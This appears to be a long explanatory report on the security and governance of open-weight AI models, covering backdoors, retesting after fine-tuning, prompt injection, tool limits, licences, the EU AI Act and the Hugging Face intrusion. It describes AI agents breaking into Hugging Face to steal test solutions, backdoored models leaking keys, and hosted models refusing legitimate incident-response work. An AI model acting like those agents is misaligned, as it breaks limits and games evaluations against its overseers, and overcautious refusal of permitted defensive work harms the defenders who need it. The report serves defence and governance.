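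Researchers have built backdoors of this kind cheaply. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, hid one in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the model ran inside a coding tool and encountered its trigger, it leaked the project's passwords and keys. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted another, BadEngram, in the built-in memory that some newer models use to recall what they have learned. They changed about 0.02% of the model's parameters.

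Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), published a month after the joint paper, describes an even smaller change. It found that an attacker could turn a capable agent model into a "sleeper agent" by editing fewer than ten neurons, the computing units inside the model. It also found that advanced AI agents can detect such edits by examining the weights. A company with an unsigned model may therefore be able to have an agent check the weights, in addition to testing the model's behaviour, but it would need access to a strong agent and could not assume that the agent would find every kind of edit.

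All three teams made these backdoors themselves, so their work shows what an attacker could do but doesn't measure how often companies download an altered model. Signing prevents one important version of the attack, in which someone changes a model after its developer publishes it, but it gives no protection if the developer put the backdoor there. F5 Labs raises this possibility for Chinese models in particular, because most of their developers do not disclose the training data and may have fine-tuned the models for reasons outsiders cannot see. The same concern applies to any developer that keeps its training data private.

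### Testing the exact version

Behaviour tests are still necessary, because a genuine file can behave badly. The retailer also needs to test the version it will run. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that three common changes can weaken a model's protections without harming its performance on ordinary tasks. The changes are fine-tuning, merging (combining the weights of several models) and compression, which often means storing each weight with fewer digits.

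This probably happens because people make these changes for a particular task and judge the result by that task. The retailer's old emails contain thousands of helpful replies and hardly any refusals, so fine-tuning on them gives the model little practice in refusing. Compression introduces small errors throughout the model, and engineers usually check that it still answers ordinary questions correctly. If correct answers to support questions rose from 94% to 95% while refusals of harmful requests fell from 90% to 70%, the retailer's usual tests would show only the improvement.

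A downloaded model's weights stay fixed, but its outputs can still vary with compression, the software that runs it, the prompts and the settings, as *Nvidia's Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything*, an opinion article in Entrepreneur, points out. NVIDIA recommends that an audit include the prompts, the documents the model searches, its guardrails and its deployment controls, and suggests its own testing tool, garak, for part of this work.

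A good test also includes harmless requests. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of more than 1,000 adversarial prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime, pairs each one with a harmless prompt to find models that refuse too much. The retailer could do the same with its own products, checking that an agent refuses to explain how to make a pressure cooker bomb but still explains how to release the pressure from a cooker safely.

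#### What public scores leave out

Public rankings can help a company choose a model before it starts its own tests. Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index on 1 December 2026 that uses Microsoft and NVIDIA's categories. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models on its own computers without safety classifiers, which is close to what the retailer gets from a download. It tests closed models through their developers' services, so their scores may include the effect of the developers' filters.

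Of the 15 risk types in the table above, the index covers only four at launch: offensive cyber, self-harm, child safety and weapons. Artificial Analysis chose harms that almost everyone condemns and left harder judgements for later versions. The postponed risks include malicious tool calls and disclosure of personal data, which are probably the retailer's two most serious. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model is suitable as a support agent.

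Tests of prompt injection are more relevant. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a customer's email. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan, an AI safety company, found large differences between models. Within 15 attempts, attackers compromised Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

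If each of 15 attacks had an independent chance of success of about 17%, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 94% (1 − 0.83^15), close to the 94.3% figure. Real attacks are not independent, but the calculation shows how a model that resists most single attempts can still fail against a persistent attacker. A support agent must read whatever strangers send, so the retailer should test it against repeated attempts. The retailer should also keep its test messages private, as Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* does, so that they do not end up in a later model's training data.

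Further training can reduce this weakness. Alice, which sells safety data and testing, says the developer AI21 used Alice's training environments to raise Nemotron 3.5 Super VL's resistance to prompt injection by 41 points. Business News This Week reproduces the company's announcement in *Alice Collaborates with Inflection AI and AI21*. Alice's points may not be comparable with Gray Swan's, but if they are, attackers would still succeed about half the time.

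### Filters, limits and human approval

Microsoft and NVIDIA accept that checks before deployment will miss some problems. Developers may also take longer to retrain and redistribute a model than attackers take to find a new attack. The two companies therefore recommend controls that a deployer can update quickly: input and output filters, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight.

The retailer could use gpt-oss-safeguard or another classifier as its filter. If the filter wrongly stops 2% of harmless messages, it will send about 200 a month to staff. At three minutes each, staff will spend ten hours a month on them. The retailer can make the filter less strict to save time, but more harmful messages will then get through.

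Rate limits reduce the number of attempts an attacker gets. At the 17% chance of success per attempt used earlier, a limit of three messages a day would lower the chance of a successful attack that day from 94% to about 43%. That is still far too high, and an attacker could open more accounts or try again the next day.

Restrictions on the tools protect the retailer better, because they work even when the attack on the model succeeds. The order system can show the agent only the logged-in customer's orders. The payment system can send refunds only to the card that paid, refuse any automatic refund above £50, and stop after 20 automatic refunds a day. A backdoored or manipulated agent could then give away at most £1,000 a day. These limits must be in the order and payment systems, because an attacker who controls the model can make it ignore a limit in its prompt.

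Refunds above £50 go to an employee. If 300 refunds a month each take four minutes to check, the retailer needs 20 hours of staff time. The check is useful only if the employee looks at the original order. Someone who reads just the agent's summary may approve a fraudulent refund because the agent described it convincingly.

### Watching for changes after launch

A company that hosts its own model has to fix it itself, so Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend watching for new variants of the model, changes to the repositories that distribute it, new ways of misusing it and newly reported vulnerabilities. They also recommend responding quickly, because attackers may read the same reports.

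For the retailer, this means giving a named employee the job and the time to do it. When the developer publishes a corrected model, the employee has to check its signature, repeat the fine-tuning and compression, and rerun all the tests. That could take days, but in the meantime the retailer can tighten the filter or switch off the refund tool within minutes.

| Control | Main risk it reduces | Cost to the retailer (invented) | What it misses |
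|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Someone altered the model after publication | An hour to set up, then minutes per check | A backdoor that the developer signed |
| Tests of the exact version | Weakened refusals, failures under prompt injection | Several days, repeated after each change | Hidden triggers and new attacks |
| Input and output filters | Harmful requests and answers | Computing power and 10 staff hours a month | Harmful text that looks ordinary |
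| Tool and rate limits | Theft through refunds, disclosure of other customers' data | A week of programming and some slower service | Small frauds below the limits |
| Human approval | Large wrongful refunds | 20 staff hours a month | Cases that the employee approves without checking |
| Monitoring for news and new versions | Known flaws that remain in the old copy | A few hours a month, and days for each update | Flaws that nobody has reported |

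The signature check is the easiest control here, but it doesn't protect against the most likely attack, a dishonest customer writing to the agent. A small company with limited time would probably reduce its risk most by restricting the agent's tools first. Microsoft and NVIDIA's order still makes sense for the model itself, because a company could otherwise spend days testing the wrong file.

### Who checks, and who benefits

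If the retailer runs the model on its own server, neither Microsoft nor NVIDIA can see whether it follows their advice. The advice also doesn't bind anyone, whereas a licence can, including NVIDIA's licence for its own models. A company has to check its own work or pay someone else to check it.

Liability gives companies a reason to follow this guidance. In *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), the law firm Cooley warns that companies that host open-weight models themselves may have no indemnity (a provider's promise to cover certain legal claims) for harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory answers, or for copyright. If the agent tells a customer that a faulty cooker is safe, the retailer may have to bear the whole cost. Cooley recommends human review, documentation and technical safeguards, much as Microsoft and NVIDIA do.

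The evidence is stronger for some measures than for others. Signatures rely on well-understood cryptography, but they help only if the developer signs its models and protects its key. The University of Waterloo's tests of 21 models and Tse and colleagues' warning about harmless fine-tuning both support testing again after every change. DeepSeek's experiment with R1 supports using filters. Limits on tools need less experimental support, because a payment system that blocks refunds above £50 will block them whatever the model outputs. The benefit of human approval is harder to predict because it depends on how carefully people check.

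Microsoft and NVIDIA both profit when businesses run open-weight models. Microsoft offers them through Azure, where OpenAI's gpt-oss models appeared "seemingly moments" after their release, according to Briggs (2025) in *CIO Talk*. NVIDIA sells the chips and publishes its own models. If open models succeed, NVIDIA's hardware and CUDA software could remain central to the industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*. NVIDIA has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, where many companies download models.

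The two companies also have a political interest. Both signed the July 2026 letter against prohibiting open weights. Three days after its publication, NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with Microsoft among its members, and the alliance asked regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". The claim that openness alone does not determine risk supports that campaign. The claim is also correct, though limited, and the practical advice does little to promote open models, since it tells customers that they may have to supply and pay for protections that a closed provider would include.

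NVIDIA influences how others measure safety. On 1 December it released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for testing models and reducing their risks, developed with Microsoft and other alliance members, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). NVIDIA therefore helps to define the risks, supplies tests for them and publishes models that others judge by the same categories. Gray Swan supported the list of risks and developed 12 benchmarks with NVIDIA, but still published the 94.3% result for NVIDIA's model. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

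Microsoft and NVIDIA plan further papers on the systems and applications that companies build around a model. These papers should matter more to the retailer, because its order system, payment limits and staff are all outside the model's weights.

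## Licence terms from NVIDIA and Meta, and legal duties in the EU

A company that ignores Microsoft and NVIDIA's advice to keep filters around an open-weight model faces no penalty from either of them. A licence can attach legal consequences to ignoring the same advice, because it grants permission to copy, change and share the model, and the developer can set conditions on that permission. NVIDIA included a condition on safety guardrails well before its joint paper with Microsoft appeared, but left it out of the licences for its newer Nemotron models.

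### NVIDIA's guardrail clause

Under section 2.1 of the NVIDIA Open Model License Agreement (NVIDIA, 2025), in the version dated 24 October 2025, a person's rights under the licence "will automatically terminate" if they bypass, disable or weaken a guardrail in the model "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". The licence defines guardrails broadly, including technical limits, safety settings, encryption and authentication.

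The exception for a replacement was new. Under the version of 28 April 2025, anyone who weakened a guardrail lost their rights, even if they replaced it. On a literal reading, a bank that swapped NVIDIA's filter for a stricter one would have lost its licence under the April terms but not under the October terms.

Neither version mentions intent, which matters because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Suppose the online retailer from the previous section fine-tunes a model under this licence, and the model's refusal rate for harmful requests falls from 90% to 70%. If trained refusals count as a guardrail, the retailer has accidentally broken the condition. The October version lets it keep its rights by adding a comparable safeguard, such as an output filter. To restore the original protection, the filter would have to stop two thirds of the harmful answers, since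 the earlier formula gives (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 2/3) = 0.1. NVIDIA doesn't define "substantially similar", so the retailer would be wise to keep its test results.

The licence ends automatically after a breach, but the model files keep working and NVIDIA is not notified. To act on a breach, NVIDIA has to learn of it, identify the person responsible and go to court. An established company would probably still take the clause seriously, because a customer or someone looking to buy the company might ask whether it has the right to use its model.

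NVIDIA can also update this licence at any time to comply with laws and regulations, and users must then accept the new terms or stop using the model. Such an update could affect copies that people already have, whereas most licence changes affect only later releases.

### What the newer Nemotron licences require

Newer models in Nemotron, NVIDIA's own open-weight family, come under three other licences, none of which contains the guardrail clause. NVIDIA can revoke the older licence over a disabled guardrail, but the Nemotron Open Model License, dated 15 December 2025, grants irrevocable rights (NVIDIA, 2025). So does the similarly named Open Model Agreement, released on 2 April 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). Neither includes the older licence's requirement to follow NVIDIA's "Trustworthy AI" terms.

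The third is OpenMDW-1.1, released on 28 May 2026 by the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open-source software. NVIDIA said at the time that it would use the licence for future Nemotron models. Dolan (2026) gives the full text in *For Approval*, a submission to the Open Source Initiative, which decides which licences count as open source. The licence lets people "deal in the Model Materials without restriction". Anyone who passes the model on must include the licence and the notices of origin. Anyone who sues over the model for patent or copyright infringement loses their rights under the licence, unless they are responding to a lawsuit against them.

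NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) lists which licence covers which model.

| Licence | Date | Guardrail clause | Nemotron models |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Open Model License | 28 April 2025 | Yes, with no exception | Some older models |
| NVIDIA Open Model License, revised | 24 October 2025 | Yes, unless the user adds a similar guardrail | Some older models |
| NVIDIA Nemotron Open Model License | 15 December 2025 | No | Nemotron 3 Nano and Super |
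| NVIDIA Open Model Agreement | 2 April 2026 | No | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni |
| OpenMDW-1.1 | 28 May 2026 | No | Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning |

Another NVIDIA licence, the Community Model License, still restricts bypassing guardrails. NVIDIA's pages name three different licences for Nemotron Parse, a model that reads documents, and two of them restrict removing guardrails. A company that uses Parse has to ask NVIDIA which licence applies.

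Several Nemotron downloads contain only a link to the licence, and NVIDIA warns that the linked terms can change without any visible change to the model's files. A company should save a dated copy of the licence with the weights and check the licence terms of any filter it adds. NVIDIA fine-tuned its own filter, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, from Google's Gemma, so Google's list of prohibited uses still applies to it. The filter therefore has more restrictions on its use than the newest models it might protect.

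The Linux Foundation presents OpenMDW as a simpler alternative to custom licences that restrict use. NVIDIA also has a reason to remove obstacles to using its models, because it sells chips. By October 2026, when NVIDIA advised companies to put their own controls around open models, a company could remove the refusals from its newest open models without breaching the licence. The loss of protection is probably small, since NVIDIA could rarely have detected a breach, but honest companies now have one less reason to replace a guardrail they remove.

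### Meta's use policy and its newer models

Meta's Llama licences restrict how people may use the models. The Llama 3.2 licence includes Meta's acceptable use policy as part of the agreement. Under the *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* and the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), anyone who uses the model agrees to the policy. The prohibited uses include military and nuclear applications, espionage, terrorism, human trafficking and harm to children, according to Business Standard's *Meta gives US military access to its AI*.

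Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 have no such list. Their conditions mostly concern copyright notices. An arms manufacturer that builds DeepSeek-R1 into a weapon does not breach R1's MIT licence, although it may break the law.

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under the Apache 2.0 licence on 10 August 2026 (Hugging Face, 2026). *Meta AI*, a page by the model-hosting company Baseten, also mentions a usage policy for Glimmer. Even if Meta has such a policy, it may not bind anyone, because the Apache licence already lets people use the model without agreeing to further limits.

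Two months later Meta published Muse Spark Open, a much larger model, on different terms. It has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Meta before it can sell access to the model through an API. This condition protects Meta's income, and Meta can enforce it much more easily than a ban on espionage because a company that sells access has to advertise the model, so Meta can find it by reading price lists.

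### The reported military use of Llama

In November 2024 Reuters reported that the Chinese military had used Llama to develop AI tools. Molly Montgomery, a public policy director at Meta, replied that any such use was "unauthorised" and contrary to company policy (quoted in Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction*). Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel's *Beyond the Binary* (2025) treats the report as an allegation, but also as evidence that developers have little power to enforce licence terms on open weights.

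Meta could have declared that the users had lost their rights, asked websites to remove altered versions, or sued. None of these steps would have deleted the military's copies, and a Chinese military institute has little reason to fear a judgment from an American court. Transformer points out that Meta could not cut off the users' access, as a company that hosts its own model can.

Three days after the Reuters report, Meta said it would make Llama available to US defence and security agencies and their contractors. The exception reportedly also covers similar agencies in the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Business Standard, which argues that it appears to contradict Meta's policy. A developer can waive its own terms, so the exception breaks no rule. But it suggests that the ban mainly held back organisations willing to obey it, since American contractors needed Meta's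 permission and the Chinese users, if the Reuters report is right, went ahead without it.

### Use limits in 500 model cards

Most popular open-weight models have no stated limits on use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy. Because a few large developers publish many models, the share of developers with a policy could be quite different.

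| What the model had | Number of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The count leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has a usage policy for them, but neither their model cards nor their licences mention it. Counting that policy would raise the share to about 40%. Excluding it is reasonable, since people who download a model are unlikely to follow a policy they have never seen.

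The 75.2% figure probably makes the cards look better than they are. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often give only a general warning, for example that the model may produce harmful content, without describing the tests or the conditions under which safety gets worse. They also found practically no relationship between a model's popularity and how much its card covers governance, so a company can't assume that a model with millions of downloads has better documentation.

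#### The conflict with permissive licences

A use policy has little legal force when a model is released under a permissive licence. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source forbids licences that exclude particular fields of activity, so an approved licence cannot ban military use. Apache 2.0 does not expressly forbid such limits, but Chae and colleagues argue that its terms rule them out. It grants broad rights, lists every condition on redistribution, and does not require people to accept it before they receive a copy. A developer can publish a separate list of forbidden uses, but the licence already permits them. OpenAI mostly avoids this conflict with gpt-oss, because the model's usage policy only requires users to comply with the law.

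Custom licences may also be hard to enforce. American courts are reluctant to enforce terms that appear only behind a link, unless users had proper notice of them. Copyright may not protect model weights, because it requires a human author and training software sets the numbers. If it doesn't, a developer would have to rely on contract law, which generally binds only people who agreed to the terms, and someone who gets an altered copy from a third party may never have agreed to them.

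In the sample, 61.4% of models had permissive licences, including ten labelled "Nvidia-open". If that label means the NVIDIA Open Model License, those ten models have less permissive terms than the rest because of the guardrail clause.

#### The three layers

Chae and colleagues propose a system with three layers. The first provides information through a standard safety card that identifies the models and synthetic data that shaped a model, explains how the developer trained it to be safe, and describes how it behaves under realistic misuse. The second is a standard use policy that sets out which uses are acceptable. The third is a licence written for AI models, based on Apache 2.0, with the use policy attached to make that policy legally binding.

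The safety card would help honest deployers most. The retailer, for example, could learn which attacks the developer had tried and repeat them after fine-tuning. The new licence would resolve the conflict with Apache 2.0, but it would not help a developer find out what someone does on a private computer. Chae and colleagues accept that violations are hard to detect and suggest other measures, such as requiring people to acknowledge the risks before downloading, letting users report misuse, and having platforms remove models with a record of misuse. Removal is the most practical of these because a platform can see what it hosts.

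NVIDIA and Meta have recently moved to less restrictive licences. Dolan reports that by August 2026 NVIDIA had adopted OpenMDW, a licence with no use policy, for 19 models. Meta used Apache 2.0 instead of its custom Llama terms for Muse Glimmer.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers whichever licence they choose. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, took effect on 2 August 2025, three days before OpenAI released gpt-oss. They apply to the provider, normally the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

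Article 53 requires a provider to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt only from the first two duties.

#### When the exemption ends

The exemption does not apply if a model poses systemic risk, meaning risk that could affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model whose training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* notes that the full requirements then apply regardless of the licence. They include testing the model against attacks, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft.

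By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. A model with 42 billion active parameters, like Muse Spark Open, would cross the threshold after training on about 40 trillion tokens.

A developer can also fail to qualify for the exemption because of its licence. Muse Spark Open's licence has a $20 million revenue limit, so it is probably not free and open-source in the Act's sense. Meta would then have to provide the full documentation even if the model posed no systemic risk.

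Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users, because open weights are hard to monitor after release. Meta refused to sign the code, as its training-data summary for the original Muse Spark confirms (Meta, 2026). The Act still applies to Meta, which must demonstrate compliance in another way.

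#### People who modify a model

In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines with an approximate test for when someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new version. They become the provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Their duties then cover only the modification.

Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing power than that. Transformer cites a study in which researchers removed Llama 2's safety training for $200. Fine-tuning a model with 42 billion active parameters on 10 million tokens takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or one four-millionth of 10²⁵. The test makes sense for deciding who should document a model, because it exempts thousands of small firms that adapt one for their own work. But it measures computing power rather than danger, so a company that makes a model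 much more dangerous with very little computing power falls below the threshold.

#### Enforcement and private users

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, as TechCentral.ie reports, or €15 million if that is more. An order to withdraw an open-weight model would not remove copies that people had already downloaded, so the Commission has most influence before release.

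The Act does not stop a private person from removing a model's refusals at home. They are not a provider under the compute test, and the Act's duties for people who use AI systems exclude purely personal, non-professional activity. Criminal law still applies to what they do with the model. For example, sending an email that impersonates a bank to collect passwords is fraud even if a model wrote it.

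A licence can bind this private user even when the Act does not. The NVIDIA Open Model License defines "You" to include individuals, so a person who disables a guardrail at home without replacing it loses the right to use the model. Disabling a guardrail does not end the user's rights under MIT, Apache 2.0 or OpenMDW.

### What each rule needs someone to detect

A filter can prevent harm if it recognises a harmful request or answer in time, without knowing who the user is or where they live. A rule that punishes people afterwards works only if someone discovers the breach, identifies who committed it and can bring them before a court or regulator, which is harder for some rules than others.

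| Rule or control | What someone has to detect | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on a hosted service | Harmful text in a request or answer | In the provider's own system, before the answer arrives |
| NVIDIA's guardrail clause | A weakened guardrail with no similar replacement | Inside the user's system, unless the user publishes the altered model |
| Meta's ban on military use | The purpose of a private project | With the user, unless someone reveals it |
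| Muse Spark Open's revenue limit | A large company that sells access | In public advertisements and company accounts |
| EU duties on providers | Missing documents, tests or reports | With a known company that has to answer the Commission |

The EU's duties and Meta's revenue limit are the easiest of these rules to enforce after the fact because they apply to companies that operate in public. The guardrail clause and the military ban can be broken in private, so a developer will usually learn of a breach only from a whistleblower, a journalist or a careless user.

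How well a penalty deters people also depends on the chance of detection. For example, a fraudster might expect to make €5,000 from fake bank emails and face a €50,000 penalty with a 1% chance of being caught. The expected penalty is €500, so the fraud still looks worthwhile. Raising the chance to 20% would bring the expected penalty to €10,000, but that is harder with a self-hosted model because investigators have to start from the victims' complaints.

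## GLM-5.2 as a hosted service and as a defender's own copy

If a provider runs a filter on its hosted model, the filter can stop harmful answers before users see them, but it can also block people who are trying to prevent harm. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, is available through Z.ai's API and as downloadable weights. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, found that the hosted version refused none of the offensive tasks in its tests. In July, Hugging Face used its own copy of GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after hosted models with stricter safeguards had refused much of the work.

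### An API that refused nothing

SaferAI ran GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's API on tasks in offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI had to leave one of the benchmarks incomplete for that model.

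Neither the model's refusals nor any filter stopped anything on those tasks. Unlike users of DeepSeek's filtered R1 service, Z.ai's customers therefore had no more protection there than people running the weights themselves.

A run without refusals doesn't prove the true rate is zero. A model that refused 3% of such requests at random would still get through 100 of them without a refusal about 5% of the time (0.97^100). But the difference from Opus 4.7 is far too large to be chance.

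The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave a more mixed assessment on 8 July. It found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow help with developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). They also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the US models CAISI used for comparison. But GLM-5.2 appeared more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models. A jailbreak test makes sense only for requests that a model would normally refuse, so GLM-5.2 must refuse some requests, and SaferAI's zero applies only to the tasks SaferAI tested.

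Some of those tasks may also have deserved an answer. Security teams write exploits to find out whether a flaw is serious, and the biology tasks were dual use, so Opus 4.7's many refusals are not simply a better result. The comparison does show that two companies selling hosted access can differ widely in what they refuse, so a customer cannot tell what a model will refuse just from knowing that the company hosts it.

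SaferAI's test also could not show what Z.ai does after it sends an answer. The company may keep records and close accounts later, which could stop a long project, but the user would already have the first answers.

### How much the missing refusals matter

An unguarded model is more dangerous if it is good at the task. SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in cybersecurity and biology. The gap with Opus 4.7 could be larger, because when Opus 4.7 refuses a task, testers have to count it as a failure or leave it out, and neither choice measures what the model could have done.

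Other tests support a gap of several months in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at the time of testing. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow tasks as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before GLM-5.2. On longer exercises, it was closer to Opus 4.5, released seven months before GLM-5.2.

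Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* tested a self-hosted copy and found it in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but less reliable. The model did well on tasks with a defined scope and made credible progress on open-ended research, such as inspecting source code and building its own tools, but it completed none of the open-ended objectives or multi-stage attacks. In mid-2026, GLM-5.2 was therefore probably more useful to a skilled attacker who could connect the steps than to a novice who needed the model to do everything.

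Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. On 14 August the company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Selected security partners got access first. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model's hacking ability by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The delay shows that a company can change its approach from one model to the next, so GLM-5.2's results are a poor guide to how Z.ai will guard later models.

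### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI (2026) later acknowledged that this happened during one of its own model evaluations. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to its timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

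Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. A person spending one minute on each event would need more than 280 hours to read it. The agents had to reconstruct the order of events, find technical traces of the intrusion, list the passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

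Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack using frontier models behind commercial APIs. This meant sending them large amounts of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the channels the attacker had used to control the compromised machines. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because, Hugging Face writes, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The first disclosure did not name the models, but according to Fortune (2026), a later report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that the safeguards treated taking an exploit apart the same way as launching one.

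The team then ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, published by NVIDIA, on its own hardware. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. This compares the analysis with slower methods of investigation, not with what Claude would have achieved without the refusals.

A more accurate filter would not necessarily have helped. Suppose 90 defenders and ten attackers submit the same attack code and ask what it does. A filter that judges only the text has to block all 100 requests or allow all 100. To tell the two groups apart, the provider needs other information, such as who the user is or what else the account has done. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from its biology cases.

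The permissive safeguards that largely explain GLM-5.2's poor result in SaferAI's test also made it useful to Hugging Face. CAISI found that they allow even exploit development, so Hugging Face probably did not need to remove any refusals before asking the model to analyse exploits.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check, before an incident, a capable model they can run themselves. It also writes that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and that it was passing its feedback to the providers. These positions are compatible because hosted safeguards can keep blocking attack material from strangers if defenders have another way to study it.

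Preparing a copy includes testing the model after downloading it. Hugging Face used a compressed model, so a defender who does the same should test that exact version on logs from a previous incident. The test should check for invented findings as well as refusals, because an analyst who trusts a false timeline may leave the attacker's access in place.

### Whether vetted access would have been enough

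The most direct remedy is for providers to approve known defenders and relax the filter for them, as OpenAI does through Daybreak. The provider would then know that a request comes from a defender, which the text alone doesn't show. Approval would have to come before the attack, though, and cover work on live attack code that someone else wrote. The filter might still block that code if the programme only covers finding flaws in a company's own software.

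Such access was also scarce. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was offline for about two weeks in June 2026 after a dispute with the US government over a jailbreak. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore it to roughly 100 vetted US organisations, mainly infrastructure operators, federal agencies and security firms. Hugging Face doesn't obviously belong to any of these groups, and it didn't mention in its disclosure whether it had applied for vetted access anywhere. The episode also shows that a provider or a government can withdraw a hosted model at short notice, even from defenders who have done nothing wrong.

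Stolen accounts are another difficulty. The intruders at Hugging Face had taken credentials for several of its services. If an attacker also got the login for a special defender's account, they could use the provider's most permissive settings, which are meant for defenders.

| Way of analysing the attack | Would the model do the work? | Who could read the logs | What the defender needs in advance |
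|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account with strict safeguards | Only part of it, in this case | The defender and the provider | An account |
| Vetted account | Probably, if the approval covers incident response | The defender and the provider | Approval and a well-protected login |
| GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's API | Probably, judging by SaferAI's test | The defender and Z.ai | An account |
| Self-hosted GLM-5.2 | Yes, in this case | The defender | Hardware, staff and a tested copy |

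Hugging Face needed a more permissive model to get past the refusals, and Z.ai's API might have provided one. The company needed its own hardware to keep the logs private. The third row separates these two needs, which Hugging Face's account combines.

### What keeping the data in-house added

Hugging Face calls privacy a second benefit, besides ending the refusals. No attacker data, including the credentials in it, left the company's systems. That matters most in the first hours of a response. Anyone who reads a stolen key in a log can use it until the company cancels it, and analysts often need the log to find out which keys to cancel. Hugging Face was also still checking whether the intruders had reached partner or customer data, so sending the log to an outside company could have created a second disclosure to investigate.

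Providers that store conversations to find misuse would have good reason to keep a log full of attack commands, because their reviewers would want to examine it. A contract can limit how long the provider keeps the log and who reads it, but the customer has to trust the provider to comply.

On 16 July, Hugging Face still did not know which model had driven the attack. If it had used OpenAI's API for the analysis, it would have sent evidence about the break-in to the company whose agents had carried it out. Self-hosting also avoided this unusual risk, without Hugging Face having to know who was responsible.

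Running the model in-house does not by itself make the analysis secure. The intruders had just moved through several of Hugging Face's clusters, so a defender in that position should use machines that the attacker cannot reach. The log may also contain a prompt injection that makes the analysing model ignore certain events. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 appeared more resistant to this kind of hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models, which is mildly reassuring, but an analyst should still limit the model's tools and check its findings against the original records.

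### Who loses time when a developer withholds weights

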